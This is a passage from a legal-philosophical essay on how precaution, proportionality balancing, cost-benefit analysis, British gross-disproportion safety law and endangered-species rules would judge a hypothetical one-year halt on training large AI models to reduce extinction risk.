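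Even if the obligation exists, it does not determine how much a state must do. The *Rio Declaration* calls for "cost-effective measures", which is a narrower test than cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that compulsory inspections would lower the risk of extinction by one in a thousand for $300 a person, while the halt would do the same for $850. An official looking for the cost-effective measure would choose the inspections, without having to put a price on a life or ask whether the reduction is worth $300. If the inspections did not exist, the halt would be the cost-effective choice whether it cost $850 or $8,500 a person.

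Under this reading, a state cannot reject all precautions merely because nobody can calculate their benefits. But somebody still has to set the goal, and an official cannot use cost-effectiveness to choose it. The halt is enough if the goal is to cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, but it falls far short if the goal is to make extinction practically impossible. The cheapest measure that achieves the second goal may be a permanent ban.

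### When inaction is dangerous too

The best-known objection to precaution, which Sunstein develops in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it can forbid every option at once. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from side effects but delays a cure for others. A government that had to avoid any action that might cause serious harm could neither approve a new drug nor withhold it.

The same applies to the example rule. Training large models might kill everyone. Halting it might delay a medicine or give the lead to a less careful developer abroad. Under the Wingspread version, the AI companies would have to prove that training is safe, but a critic could ask the government to prove that halting is safe. Neither the companies nor the government could do so.

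Defenders of Wingspread can reply that the burden of proof applies only to new technologies, not to the rules that restrict them. This avoids the paralysis, but it needs a justification, because patients can die from lack of a medicine as well as from its side effects. One possible justification is that people know the dangers of life without a technology better than the dangers of life with it. That is often true, but less so for AI if foreign rivals keep developing it.

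The Rio version does not need this help because it only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. It therefore cannot forbid both options, but it also gives no basis for choosing between them. A government that considered the evidence and decided the halt was too expensive would not violate it.

Versions of the precautionary principle that apply only to catastrophes also work when only one option risks catastrophe. If training could kill everyone and halting it could at worst kill several thousand people, a principle limited to extinction restricts training but not the halt. Gardiner's version works this way when a precaution guarantees a tolerable outcome.

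The philosopher Daniel Steel makes this a formal requirement in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Whoever invokes the principle has to state how serious a harm must be and how much evidence there must be for it. If the same standards would also forbid the precaution, the principle cannot justify it. Among the precautions that pass, he favours those with fewer drawbacks.

If the standard is a scientifically plausible danger of many deaths, the halt fails Steel's test when it plausibly delays an important medicine. If the standard is a plausible danger of extinction, the halt passes, because the delay would not kill everyone. A government should set the standard before it considers a particular measure, because it could otherwise be tempted to choose whichever standard gives the result it wants.

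Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle avoids paralysis because regulators who use it count the dangers of both regulating and not regulating. Its first two steps differ from ordinary cost-benefit analysis mainly in their margin of safety. Only the last step, maximin, can still cause paralysis, because it gives no guidance when both options could end in the same disaster.

A halt could create this situation if a reckless rival carried on. Extinction would then be a plausible result of either halting or not halting, and Steel's test would block the halt even at the highest standard of harm. The government would have to judge which course was more likely to end in extinction before ordering a halt, though it might not need to put a number on either risk.

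## The objection that balancing has no determinate answer

When both halting and not halting could end in extinction, a government compares the chance of the same harm under each option. Judges who apply strict-sense proportionality usually have to compare different kinds of things, such as a company's freedom and the public's safety. In 1988 Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in a case about interstate trade that this kind of comparison is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

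*La racionalidad de la ponderación ante la objeción de «inconmensurabilidad»* (Machín Mezher, 2026) reports that three American justices relied on this objection in a 2023 dispute over pork, and that Lord Leggatt endorsed it in a 2025 dissent in the UK Supreme Court.

Critics of balancing tend to treat three complaints as one: that the values have no common measure, that the law gives no standard for weighing them, and that judges can reach any result they like. The complaints need separate answers, because someone can accept one and reject the others. A judge might think, for instance, that freedom and safety can be compared but that her constitution doesn't say how.

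### Values without a common measure

The legal philosopher Francisco Urbina developed Scalia's point into a full argument. He imagines a buyer who cares equally about beauty and size and has to choose between a beautiful small house and an ugly large one. His argument is roughly this:

1. A person can weigh two options against each other only if a single property captures everything that matters about both.
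2. Beauty cannot be converted into size, and no third property captures both.
3. Neither house is therefore better overall, and they are not equally good either.

The same reasoning applies to courts, with freedom and health in place of beauty and size. The British government raised the minimum age for marriage visas from 18 to 21 to deter forced marriages, but the change also affected thousands of young couples who had married freely. Urbina asks how many forced marriages the rule would have to prevent to make up for that. A judge can call one effect serious and the other light, but he thinks these grades measure different things. He writes that three dragons are more than one dragon, but they are not more than, fewer than or equal to 33 years.

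Urbina does not conclude that the buyer's choice is irrational. She has a reason to pick either house, though neither reason defeats the other. Another consideration may also settle the choice, such as a promise to her mother to buy the family home.

Most defenders of balancing reject the first premise. They distinguish incommensurable values, which no common scale can measure, from incomparable values, which cannot be ranked as better, worse or equal. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, who defend Alexy's theory, and the Brazilian legal scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva argue that values can be incommensurable without being incomparable. People can rank options without knowing how far apart they are. Nobody has a unit for personal liberty, but prison plainly restricts it more than an evening curfew does.

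Urbina could accept that example, because it involves only one value. Machín Mezher gives an example with two values. A traveller equally likes beaches for their heat and mountains for their cold. If the beach will be very hot this week and the mountain only slightly cold, the beach is the sensible choice. He argues that a judge who calls two interferences "light" means that they matter equally for the decision, and need not think that the losses are of the same kind.

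Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, thinks Scalia's comparison of a length with a weight is misleading. Nobody can convert one into the other, but constitutional interests are more like apples and oranges. T. Alexander Aleinikoff, often cited as an opponent of balancing, noted that a shopper can weigh both fruits or compare their prices per pound. Borowski adds that a judge only needs to rank the interests. If the public's health outweighs the companies' freedom by any margin, the measure stands.

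This defence fits ordinary balancing better than it fits the weight formula, because nobody can multiply or divide ranks. The legal scholar Niels Petersen objects that the choice of numbers for the formula can decide the case. Borowski replies that a three-step scale is nearly as easy to justify as a ranking and still permits the arithmetic. The example rule supports Petersen, because on the weakest evidence the halt failed when the seriousness scale had three steps and passed when it had nine.

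Petersen's objection doesn't affect a simple ranking of two certain effects. But even if a judge ranks extinction as worse than lost freedom, that ranking doesn't determine how far to discount an extinction that will probably never happen.

### When neither option is better

Some options do seem impossible to rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang asks readers to suppose that neither a career in law nor one in philosophy is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, adding $10 to the law salary would make law the better career. That hardly seems enough, so the careers were not exactly equal. Many philosophers conclude that they are incomparable. Chang instead proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and calls such options "on a par".

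She supports this with an argument from extreme cases. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Picasso was more creative, but Mozart was certainly more creative than a bad painter. Suppose the bad painter improves a little at a time until he is as creative as Picasso. A tiny improvement can hardly turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must still be comparable with the improved painter, and therefore with Picasso.

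However, arguments built from tiny steps can reach false conclusions. Losing one hair never makes a man bald, but losing all of them does. Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, thinks hard proportionality cases are vague in much the same way. The visa rule would clearly be disproportionate if it prevented almost no forced marriages, and clearly proportionate if it prevented a great many and hardly affected other couples. Between these extremes, he thinks, the claim that the burden is too great can be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

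Machín Mezher also rejects parity. He thinks people find options hard to rank when they have not said precisely enough what they want. In his example, a student must choose between a teacher who explains well but marks harshly and one who explains badly but marks generously. The student divides each criterion into two parts and scores each of the four parts out of ten.

| What the student wants | First teacher | Second teacher |
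|---|---|---|
| Clear explanations | 8.75 | 1.8 |
| Entertaining classes | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| High marks | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Little study time | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 18.45 | 19.8 |

The second teacher wins, so the two were not on a par. But the result depends on weighting all four items equally. If the student gave marks and study time a tenth less weight, the first teacher would win by 18.4 to 18.15. Machín Mezher accepts that the weights can vary and says the student need only adjust them. This works for a student, who can set the weights by his own preferences, but a judge has to justify her weights to people who disagree with them.

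The disagreement between Chang and Endicott has practical consequences. If imposing the halt and refusing it were exactly equal, a judge could toss a coin, and cutting the cost from $850 to $840 a person would decide the matter. If they were on a par, the same cut would probably change nothing. According to Chang, the judge would then have to commit herself to one side or settle for a lesser consideration, such as consistency with earlier law. Endicott thinks that a vague case has no right answer, but that the legal system may have good reasons to let judges decide anyway.

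Da Silva would leave cases of parity to the legislature, as Alexy does with ties. Parity would cover more cases than ties would, because a small advantage on one side is not enough to end it.

### No standard in the law

Habermas's complaint that balancing lacks rational standards can be true even if all values are comparable. A court has authority because it applies law that others have made. But the constitution lists rights without stating their weights, so a judge who balances two rights has to supply the weights herself, from habit or her own convictions, and her judgment then rests on something other than the law.

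Alexy replies that a judge should compare the two effects by their importance for the constitution, and that lawyers can argue rationally about this as they do about other legal questions. Urbina thinks the problem remains, because the constitution created the conflict by protecting both values. Following Endicott, he adds that a common criterion does not help if applying it requires the same impossible comparison.

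Borowski defends the more modest claim that balancing settles some cases and leaves others open. He distinguishes radical sceptics, who think balancing never leads to a rational result, from radical optimists, who think it always leads to exactly one. In his view hardly anyone is a radical optimist, although critics often treat supporters of balancing as if they were. He also points out that nobody expects complete certainty when judges interpret a statute, so it is odd to demand it of balancing.

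Borowski's claim is reasonable, but it doesn't prove much. A method that settled only the obvious cases would satisfy it, and nobody needs a method for those. Following Alexy, he says the cases the method settles must form an interesting enough class, but he does not estimate how large that class is.

Machín Mezher, who thinks that balancing is rational, concedes a good deal to Habermas here. Constitutions reproduce a society's deep disagreements, so they are imperfect guides for a judge comparing values. She can recognize the clear cases, but in the rest she may substitute her own perspective for the constitution's. He regards this as a danger to the rule of law rather than a flaw in the reasoning.

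The danger is probably greater with new technologies. Judges can fill some gaps with their many precedents on tobacco, insults and pesticides, but they have none on the freedom to train a model that might kill everyone. The closest German precedent, the collider decision, requires the state to practically exclude an apocalyptic outcome, but it does not establish how much a company's freedom weighs against a remaining risk.

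A judge also has to decide which interests to weigh. The Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis complained that courts treat nearly everything people want to do as a right, even driving uptown on Lexington Avenue. *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality* (Kyritsis, 2025) reprints his criticism with several replies, some of which defend the broad view of freedom. Those who share his doubts argue that nobody has even a provisional right to endanger other people. On their view, a court need not weigh an infectious person's freedom to leave home against the public's safety.

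On this view, an AI company has no right to train a lethal model, so there is no freedom for a court to weigh against a ban. This would make the case for the example rule much simpler if anyone could recognise the lethal models in advance. But the rule halts the training of all the largest models, and the chance of disaster without it is only 1%. In 99 cases out of 100 it restricts work that would not have killed everyone, and a judge still has to decide how much the freedom to do that work is worth.

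### Can judges reach any result they like?

The remaining complaint is that words like "light" and "serious" are loose enough to support opposite verdicts. Critics argue that judges have political preferences and that, because nothing in the procedure stops them, they will choose the grades that lead to the result they prefer and present the decision as a weighing. Bernhard Schlink, a German critic, speaks of "decisionism", and Aleinikoff compares balancing to a black box.

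The grades are loose. If a judge calls the burden of the halt serious instead of moderate, the burden's score doubles from 2 to 4 on the three-step scale, which can be enough to make the halt unconstitutional. Researchers have begun to test whether judges take advantage of this.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged whether targeted killings of suspected terrorists were proportionate. Their judgments responded to the facts, as the theory requires, but also correlated with their ideological preferences. The researchers found no sign that these preferences distorted how the experts processed the facts. They had expected ideology to matter less under the full proportionality test than under strict-sense balancing alone, but the results were similar.

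Other experiments are more encouraging. Van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, varied how they described legal cases to administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects. The wording barely affected the judges' assessments of proportionality, although the judges were still open to other biases in decisions that did not involve proportionality. This gives some hope that a court would treat the halt the same way whether the lawyers defending it said that it cuts the danger by a tenth or by one chance in a thousand.

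*“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* describes a study of 253 sitting judges. Like 800 members of the public, they were divided along cultural lines about climate change. On legal problems, judges with different outlooks largely agreed, whereas law students split along the same lines as the public, though less sharply. But the problems involved interpreting statutes, so the judges had a text to work from and did not have to weigh two rights.

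Together, these experiments are evidence against the claim that judges can reach any result they like, because facts and training constrain them. The experiments do not show that structured balancing makes judges more predictable than another method would. Research on how the parts of the test affect decisions is recent. Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), in *Necessity or balancing*, point out that scholars had argued, without experimental evidence, about which step protects rights better.

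In a case about AI, a judge's prior opinions would probably matter at least as much as they did for the experts on targeted killings. An army can estimate the effects of a strike from earlier strikes, but a judge who already agrees with Hubinger or with LeCun would find little reason in the record of AI to change her mind.

### False precision in prices

Cost-benefit analysis gives lives and profits a common unit, money, which seems to avoid Scalia's problem, but Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling deny that money measures what matters. The extra pay a worker accepts for a dangerous job reflects her own choices and her need for money, not what a company owes to people it endangers without asking them. An analyst who uses her pay to value their lives treats these two different things as the same, which leaves Scalia's problem unsolved.

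Even someone who accepts the prices can object that the results look more exact than they are. Suppose that a life is worth $10 million, that the danger is between 0.01% and 10%, and that testing catches between one in 1,000 and one in ten of the lethal systems. The benefit of the halt is then between $1 and $100,000 per person. An analyst who wants the halt to pass or fail can choose numbers within these ranges that give that result. Jones's calculations are similarly sensitive, and the best level of spending on AI safety in them ranges from nothing to almost 30% of GDP.

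Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that people can challenge an assumption they can see. Johnson disagreed with Posner's price of $50,000 a life, substituted another and recalculated the result. Readers can do the same with the halt, and calculate how well the tests must work to justify its $850 cost.

| Chance of extinction without the halt | Share of lethal systems that testing must catch |
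|---|---|
| 10% | 0.085% |
| 1% | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | 85% |

Two people who disagree about the halt can use this table to find out why. One may put the danger at 1% and the other at 0.01%, even if they agree about everything else, including the value of a life. Publishing the table is more honest than publishing only a total, which could hide that disagreement.

Borowski claims a similar advantage for the weight formula, which separates the calculation from the premises and so shows which premises a judge has to defend. This is true, but the judge's readers have less to check than readers of a cost-benefit analysis. They can see that the judge called a burden moderate and disagree, but no measurement would prove either side right. In a cost-benefit analysis, a better estimate of the danger would immediately change the result.

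The reply about visible assumptions does not answer Ackerman and Heinzerling's main objection. If money is the wrong measure of a life, replacing $10 million with another sum won't help. A critic who rejects that measure can still follow the American guidance and judge whether the halt is worth $850 a person, without pricing a life. But her answer has implications for the price of a life, as some variations on the halt show.

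### Certain and improbable extinction

Suppose first that we know with certainty that everyone will die without the halt and survive with it. Chang's argument from extreme cases seems to give a quick answer to Scalia. Losing a year of commercial freedom is plainly less bad than extinction, so a judge can compare the two without a common unit.

This case is a little too easy, though, because extinction would also end the companies' freedom. The halt is better for both values, so the judge doesn't have to weigh one against the other. A harder test is a system that would certainly kill a million people but leave its developers unharmed. Here the two values conflict, and a year's delay still seems a small loss compared with the deaths it would prevent. Urbina's general reply to such examples is that an intuition about large gains and small losses is not enough without an account of how the reasoning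 works. But his own position seems to imply that neither course is better overall unless some further moral rule decides the matter, and that is harder to believe than the intuition.

The difficulty returns when extinction is merely possible but the burden of the halt is certain. In the next table, the halt always costs $850 a person, and the chance that it saves everyone varies. The last column gives the value of a life at which the benefit equals the cost.

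| Chance that the halt saves everyone | Break-even value of a life |
|---|---|
| Certain | $850 |
| 1 in 100 | $85,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the example rule) | $850,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $85 million |
| 1 in a billion | $850 billion |

Hardly anyone would reject the halt in the first row or insist on it in the last. If Chang is right about small steps, freedom and survival remain comparable in every row. But her argument does not determine where the answer changes from yes to no, and neither does ranking extinction above lost freedom. Endicott would expect a range in the middle with no definite answer.

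A judge who decides such cases will gradually reveal the price she puts on a life. Suppose she upholds the halt when the chance is 1 in 1,000 and strikes it down when the chance is 1 in 100,000. If the $850 is the whole burden, her decisions imply that a life is worth between $850,000 and $85 million, a range that includes the $10 million American agencies use. She may object that the burden also includes the loss of research freedom, which has no price. Including that loss raises both limits, because the same chance of survival then has to justify a larger burden, but it doesn't remove them.

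The judge could avoid naming a price by starting from a bargain that people already accept. The workers in Sunstein's example take $600 to face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so two such bargains total $1,200 for a 1-in-5,000 risk. The halt removes five times that risk for $850, so anyone who thinks the workers' terms are fair should think the halt is good value. By the same comparison, an $850 halt that removed only a 1-in-100,000 risk would be poor value, because it would cost more than one worker's bargain and remove a tenth of the risk. Chang's method is similar, since the judge moves from a clear case to an unclear one. Both methods fail if the two cases are not comparable, and Ackerman and Heinzerling would say that a worker's bargain about her own risk is not comparable to the halt.

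Much of the disagreement about AI does not involve incommensurable values. Hubinger and LeCun presumably agree that human extinction would be far worse than a year without new models. They disagree about how likely extinction is, and therefore about which row of the table describes the world, and no theory of value can settle that question.

A halt can also cause deaths. If it delays a medicine, a judge has to compare the patients who would die without it with the people the halt is expected to save. Lives are at stake on both sides, so Scalia's objection does not apply to this part of the comparison. Doctors and statisticians would have to give the judge an estimate of how many patients would die because of a year's delay.

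## Rules that limit or replace balancing

Some lawmakers and economists do not trust an even comparison of burden and benefit when lives or irreplaceable things are at stake. British safety law requires companies to take precautions even when they cost several times what they are worth. The safe minimum standard, which economists devised for natural resources, requires a society to protect what it cannot replace unless the cost is unacceptable. An absolute bar forbids a harm regardless of the benefit.

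### Gross disproportion in British safety law

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk had to be weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and the owner would escape liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim. However, regulators apply the same test to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable".

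The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the test as a bias on the side of safety. A company may refuse a precaution only if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure is not justified if its costs exceed its benefits, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. No court has set a different factor for safety law, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for one. But in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports the rules of thumb that nuclear inspectors took from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

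HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 prices. HSE thinks multiplying this benefit by more than 10 to set the spending limit is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

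Inspectors ignore whether a particular company can afford a measure, because they want to treat competitors equally. They also count only the company's own costs, so a customer's loss would not strengthen its case against the measure. A company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk that HSE considers intolerable.

HSE expects the higher factor to compensate for imprecise estimates, because mistakes about grave dangers kill more people. Uncertainty about a danger therefore strengthens the case for acting, whereas in Alexy's weight formula it weakens that case. Under the example rule, testing has to expose one in 118 lethal systems for the halt to break even. With a factor of 10, the halt would be compulsory even if testing exposed only about one in 1,180.

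HSE thinks the judgment should reflect the number of people who could die at once, since society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. Irreversibility has less influence on the judgment. HSE says irreversible effects inspire dread, but companies have to consider such concerns only where regulations or official guidance require it.

### A factor of ten for a whole population

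The halt costs $850 a person and brings a benefit of $10,000, so it passes without any help from the factor. The trouble starts when a government asks how much it would have to spend on a cut of this size. With a factor of 10, the limit is

10 × $10,000 = $100,000 a person,

which is more than a year's GDP of $85,000. Even a factor of 2 would require up to $20,000, or almost a quarter of GDP.

HSE can disregard a company's finances because a company that cannot afford to operate safely can close and others can take over its business, but a society has no such alternative. The gross disproportion factor also diverts money from other ways of saving lives. A government that applied it would spend up to $100 million for each life it expected to save from AI, while hospitals or pandemic defences might save one for $10 million. At this scale, gross disproportion needs a separate cap on spending,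 and the cap would then determine how much the government spends.

The test has another limit that matters for AI. HSE could not stop a business altogether by rejecting a design that the business needs for its essential purpose. It could only ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a company that exists to train the largest models would surely argue that its case is one of them. That argument would be stronger against a permanent ban than against a one-year halt.

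### The plan to drop the word "gross"

A government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton criticised the gross disproportion test in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). It reported that in nuclear practice the disproportion factor falls from 10 at the upper limit in the regulator's guidance to 1 at the level where inspectors normally stop asking for more safety measures. The taskforce also considered the case law inconsistent. In 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute.

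The taskforce proposed a plain test of proportionality instead. Regulators would consider the kind of hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost of the precaution, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that this test is the same in substance as one his law firm had submitted.

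The taskforce also wanted more cost-benefit analysis. Nuclear companies often calculate how much a measure reduces risk but seldom compare the reduction with the measure's cost, and they base most safety decisions on verbal arguments. This complaint is fair, because a factor of 3 or 10 is of little use if nobody has calculated the ratio of costs to benefits.

In March, the UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define the term in legislation by the end of the year without reducing protection. (The document's summary of the test reverses cost and benefit, describing a duty to take measures unless their *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to their cost.) Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that by late September only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that clarifications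 of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, calls for closer scrutiny of the move to proportionality, because nuclear regulators have traditionally applied that idea in a highly precautionary way. If Parliament drops the word "gross", the factor will presumably move towards 1. This would not affect the example rule, but it could matter for a precaution that costs three times its measured benefit and guards against a danger nobody can measure well.

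### The safe minimum standard

In *Resource Conservation* (1952), the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for resources that renew themselves only while enough of them remain. A herd, for example, recovers if hunters spare enough animals, but below a certain number it dies out, whatever anyone spends later. He called the range below that number the critical zone and advised societies to keep resources out of it. He thought this would usually cost little compared with the loss it might prevent.

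In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), Richard Bishop made this into a decision rule, under which society should keep the safe minimum unless the cost is unacceptably large. The rule doesn't require anyone to put a price on the species or estimate the chance that it will prove useful. A species keeps its protection until somebody shows that the cost is unacceptably large, whereas cost-benefit analysis would end that protection whenever the measured benefits fell short of the costs.

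Bishop had supported the rule with a worst-case argument that he and Richard Ready later found unreliable. Their *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard* (1991) compares two situations. In one, a plant is known to cure a disease, but the disease may never break out. In the other, the disease is certain to break out, but the plant may not cure it. Suppose the disease would cost $100 billion and protecting the plant costs $1 billion.

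| | Largest loss if the disease is uncertain | Largest loss if the cure is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the plant | $1 billion | $101 billion |
| Let it die out | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Maximin favours protecting the plant when it is uncertain whether the disease will occur, and giving it up when it is uncertain whether the plant will provide a cure. The halt is like the second case, because testing may miss the lethal system. The safe minimum standard therefore needs another justification, such as fairness to later generations, who cannot get an extinct species back.

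The safe minimum standard is difficult to apply to AI. Biologists can estimate how many animals a herd needs to survive, but nobody knows where the critical zone for AI begins. The halt leaves a 0.9% chance of extinction, which hardly anyone would call a safe minimum. An official who asked only whether the cost was acceptable would also treat a halt that catches one lethal system in ten the same as one that catches one in a million.

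Bishop accepted that economists can estimate the cost but cannot determine when it becomes unacceptable, which depends heavily on who decides. An AI company might find a one-month halt unacceptable, while someone who agrees with Hubinger might accept losing a tenth of GDP. A court has no obvious basis for choosing between them. Parliament could set a ceiling in advance, say 2% of GDP a year, before it knows which projects the ceiling will affect. The halt would cost less than that, but the number would still be a political choice, and a later parliament could change it.

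### Proportionality turned round

Proportionality limits the state's power over citizens. In *Ecological proportionality* (2013), the German environmental lawyer Gerd Winter argues that people's power over nature needs a similar limit, so anyone who damages nature should have to justify it in the same four steps. The table applies both versions of proportionality to AI, with human survival replacing nature in Winter's version.

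| Step | The state justifies a halt | The company justifies training |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | The halt protects people's lives | The models serve a worthwhile purpose |
| Suitability | The halt makes AI safer | Training will achieve that purpose |
| Necessity | No milder measure works as well | No safer method works as well |
| Strict-sense proportionality | The burden on companies is not excessive | The danger is not excessive |

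The largest change, shown in the first row, is that Winter's version requires a company to explain why it wants to train a model, which ordinary proportionality does not. The more serious the possible damage, the stronger the reason must be. Profit might justify a small danger, but only a public interest could justify sacrificing a rare habitat. Winter considers the search for alternatives the most important step. For AI, this could mean asking whether smaller models designed for medical research would provide most of the medical benefits.

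He admits that applying the full test everywhere would be too ambitious, but parts of it are already law. Under the EU rules for the Natura 2000 network of nature reserves, authorities may approve a project that harms a site only if there is no alternative and an overriding public interest requires it. The developer's country must then compensate by protecting nature elsewhere.

Winter objects that qualitative balancing has no criteria, but his own last step still requires it. He would reject a project only if the damage is *excessive*, so his wording does not favour nature in a tie. The Natura 2000 rule is stricter because the public interest must outweigh the damage.

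Such rules can be expensive. The owner of Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction on the English coast, has to protect fish from the cooling pipes. Carbonez (2026) reports in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* that underwater loudspeakers should save fewer than one salmon, fewer than one sea trout, six river lampreys, 18 allis shad and between about 100 and 528 twaite shad a year. The loudspeakers and two other protections for fish will together cost more than $926 million. Supporters of nuclear power argue that spending the money elsewhere would do more for nature.

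The UK government has since decided to relax the rules. Under new guidance, officials are to exclude speculative risks and accept compensation that differs in kind from the damage. In some cases nuclear developers will be able to make a single payment instead of protecting a particular site. Such payments may well be better for fish, because the money can restore another river, but they would be useless for extinction-scale harm, which nobody can offset elsewhere. Excluding speculative risks would also give an AI company its best argument, even if the company had the burden of justification.

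### A dam, a fish and a committee

The US Supreme Court enforced the Endangered Species Act of 1973 as an absolute bar in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). The Act required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise an endangered species. In August 1973, while the Tennessee Valley Authority was building the Tellico Dam, a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river. The reservoir would have destroyed the fish's only known population.

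The dam was almost finished by the time of the ruling. Congress had spent more than $100 million on it and kept funding it after the discovery. The judges nevertheless stopped the project by six votes to three. They held that Congress had meant to halt the extinction of species "whatever the cost" and that it regarded the value of species as incalculable. They added that a court could hardly weigh a fixed sum against an incalculable value and had no power to do so anyway. The judges were interpreting a statute. They did not say that the constitution protects species or that extinction always outweighs money, so Congress could still change the rule.

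Within months, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad" because it can permit an extinction. The committee has six senior federal officials and a member from each affected state. At least five members must agree that no reasonable alternative exists, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species, and that the project is in the public interest and of regional or national significance. Congress had in effect replaced the absolute bar with something close to Bishop's safe minimum standard, with the committee deciding when the costs of protection are too high.

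In the Tellico Dam case, cost-benefit analysis gave the species more protection than Congress did. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, concluded that the benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. Later that year Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill, and the Tennessee Valley Authority filled the reservoir. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more.

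The committee was more permissive in 1992, when it approved 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl, although the government later withdrew its request for an exemption. In March 2026 it exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, home of Rice's whale, of which perhaps 50 remain. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had found the exemption necessary for national security. The Act requires the committee to grant an exemption after such a finding, even if nobody has shown that the benefits outweigh the loss.

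That clause would seriously weaken a ban on dangerous AI. Governments already regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security, so a defence minister could easily make such a finding for the systems that worry people most.

### Lives that the state may not weigh

A constitutional bar is harder to remove. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone meant to use as a weapon against people. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void. It held that the power breached the division of powers, because the constitution did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency, and that it violated human dignity together with the right to life.

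The judges held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because that would treat the passengers as objects, used only to rescue others. It made no difference that the passengers would probably die within minutes, because a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one. The number of people on the ground did not matter either. The judges also doubted that officials could know enough in time, since a minister would often have to give the order on suspicion.

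The state's duty to protect the people on the ground did not change the result, because the state may choose only among means that the constitution permits to fulfil that duty. If only the attackers were on board, shooting down the aircraft would not violate human dignity, and the judges considered it proportionate in principle.

The ruling forbids the state from killing innocent people to save others, but it does not forbid every policy that leads to deaths. If the one-year halt delays a medicine and a patient dies, the state has not killed her or used her death to save others. A German court would probably treat her case under the duty to protect, which allows balancing. The ban would apply if the state had to kill innocent people to stop a lethal AI system, for example by bombing a data centre with its staff inside.

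The judges left open whether a person might have a duty to sacrifice her life when this is the only way to save the whole political community. They did not need to decide this because the Act did not cover attacks of that kind. The judgment therefore does not establish that dignity would prevail over the survival of humanity.

### The Inter-American Court on irreversible damage

In July 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, published an advisory opinion on the climate emergency, OC-32/25. Chile and Colombia had asked what human rights law requires of states. By four votes to three, the judges recognised a peremptory norm, a rule of international law from which no state may depart, even by treaty. The norm prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly affect the vital balance of the common ecosystem on which life depends.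 The judges reasoned that other rights are worth little if the conditions for life disappear.

This is narrower than a ban on irreversible environmental damage, because a mine that destroys one valley would not normally threaten the balance that makes life possible. It is also an uncertain basis for a rule on AI, since a machine that killed every human might leave the ecosystem largely intact.

The opinion's authority is also open to dispute. A norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such, and a divided regional court cannot establish that acceptance alone. Later in July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave its own opinion on climate change, which found strict duties to prevent significant harm but did not adopt the peremptory norm.

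The Inter-American judges also did not specify how likely the damage must be. The carbon dioxide from a single car journey adds slightly to irreversible warming, but they plainly did not mean to forbid every such journey. For climate policy, they asked states for enhanced due diligence, which requires a high level of effort but does not guarantee a result. Officials still have to decide how much effort is enough.

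### When every option carries some risk

A rule that forbids an act can always be obeyed, because it is always possible not to act. A German minister can obey the 2006 judgment by not giving the order to fire, however bad the alternatives are. A rule that forbids taking a risk can be impossible to obey, because every option may carry that risk. If training an AI system might cause extinction, and halting might do so by leaving the lead to a reckless rival, a government that may not accept any chance of extinction has no lawful option.

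The American prohibition was easier to apply because the judges in the Tellico case accepted that the reservoir would destroy the fish's known habitat. Congress has since relaxed the wording, so agencies must ensure only that an action is "not likely" to jeopardise a species. The German collider standard also allows a very small risk, because it requires only that an apocalyptic outcome be practically excluded.

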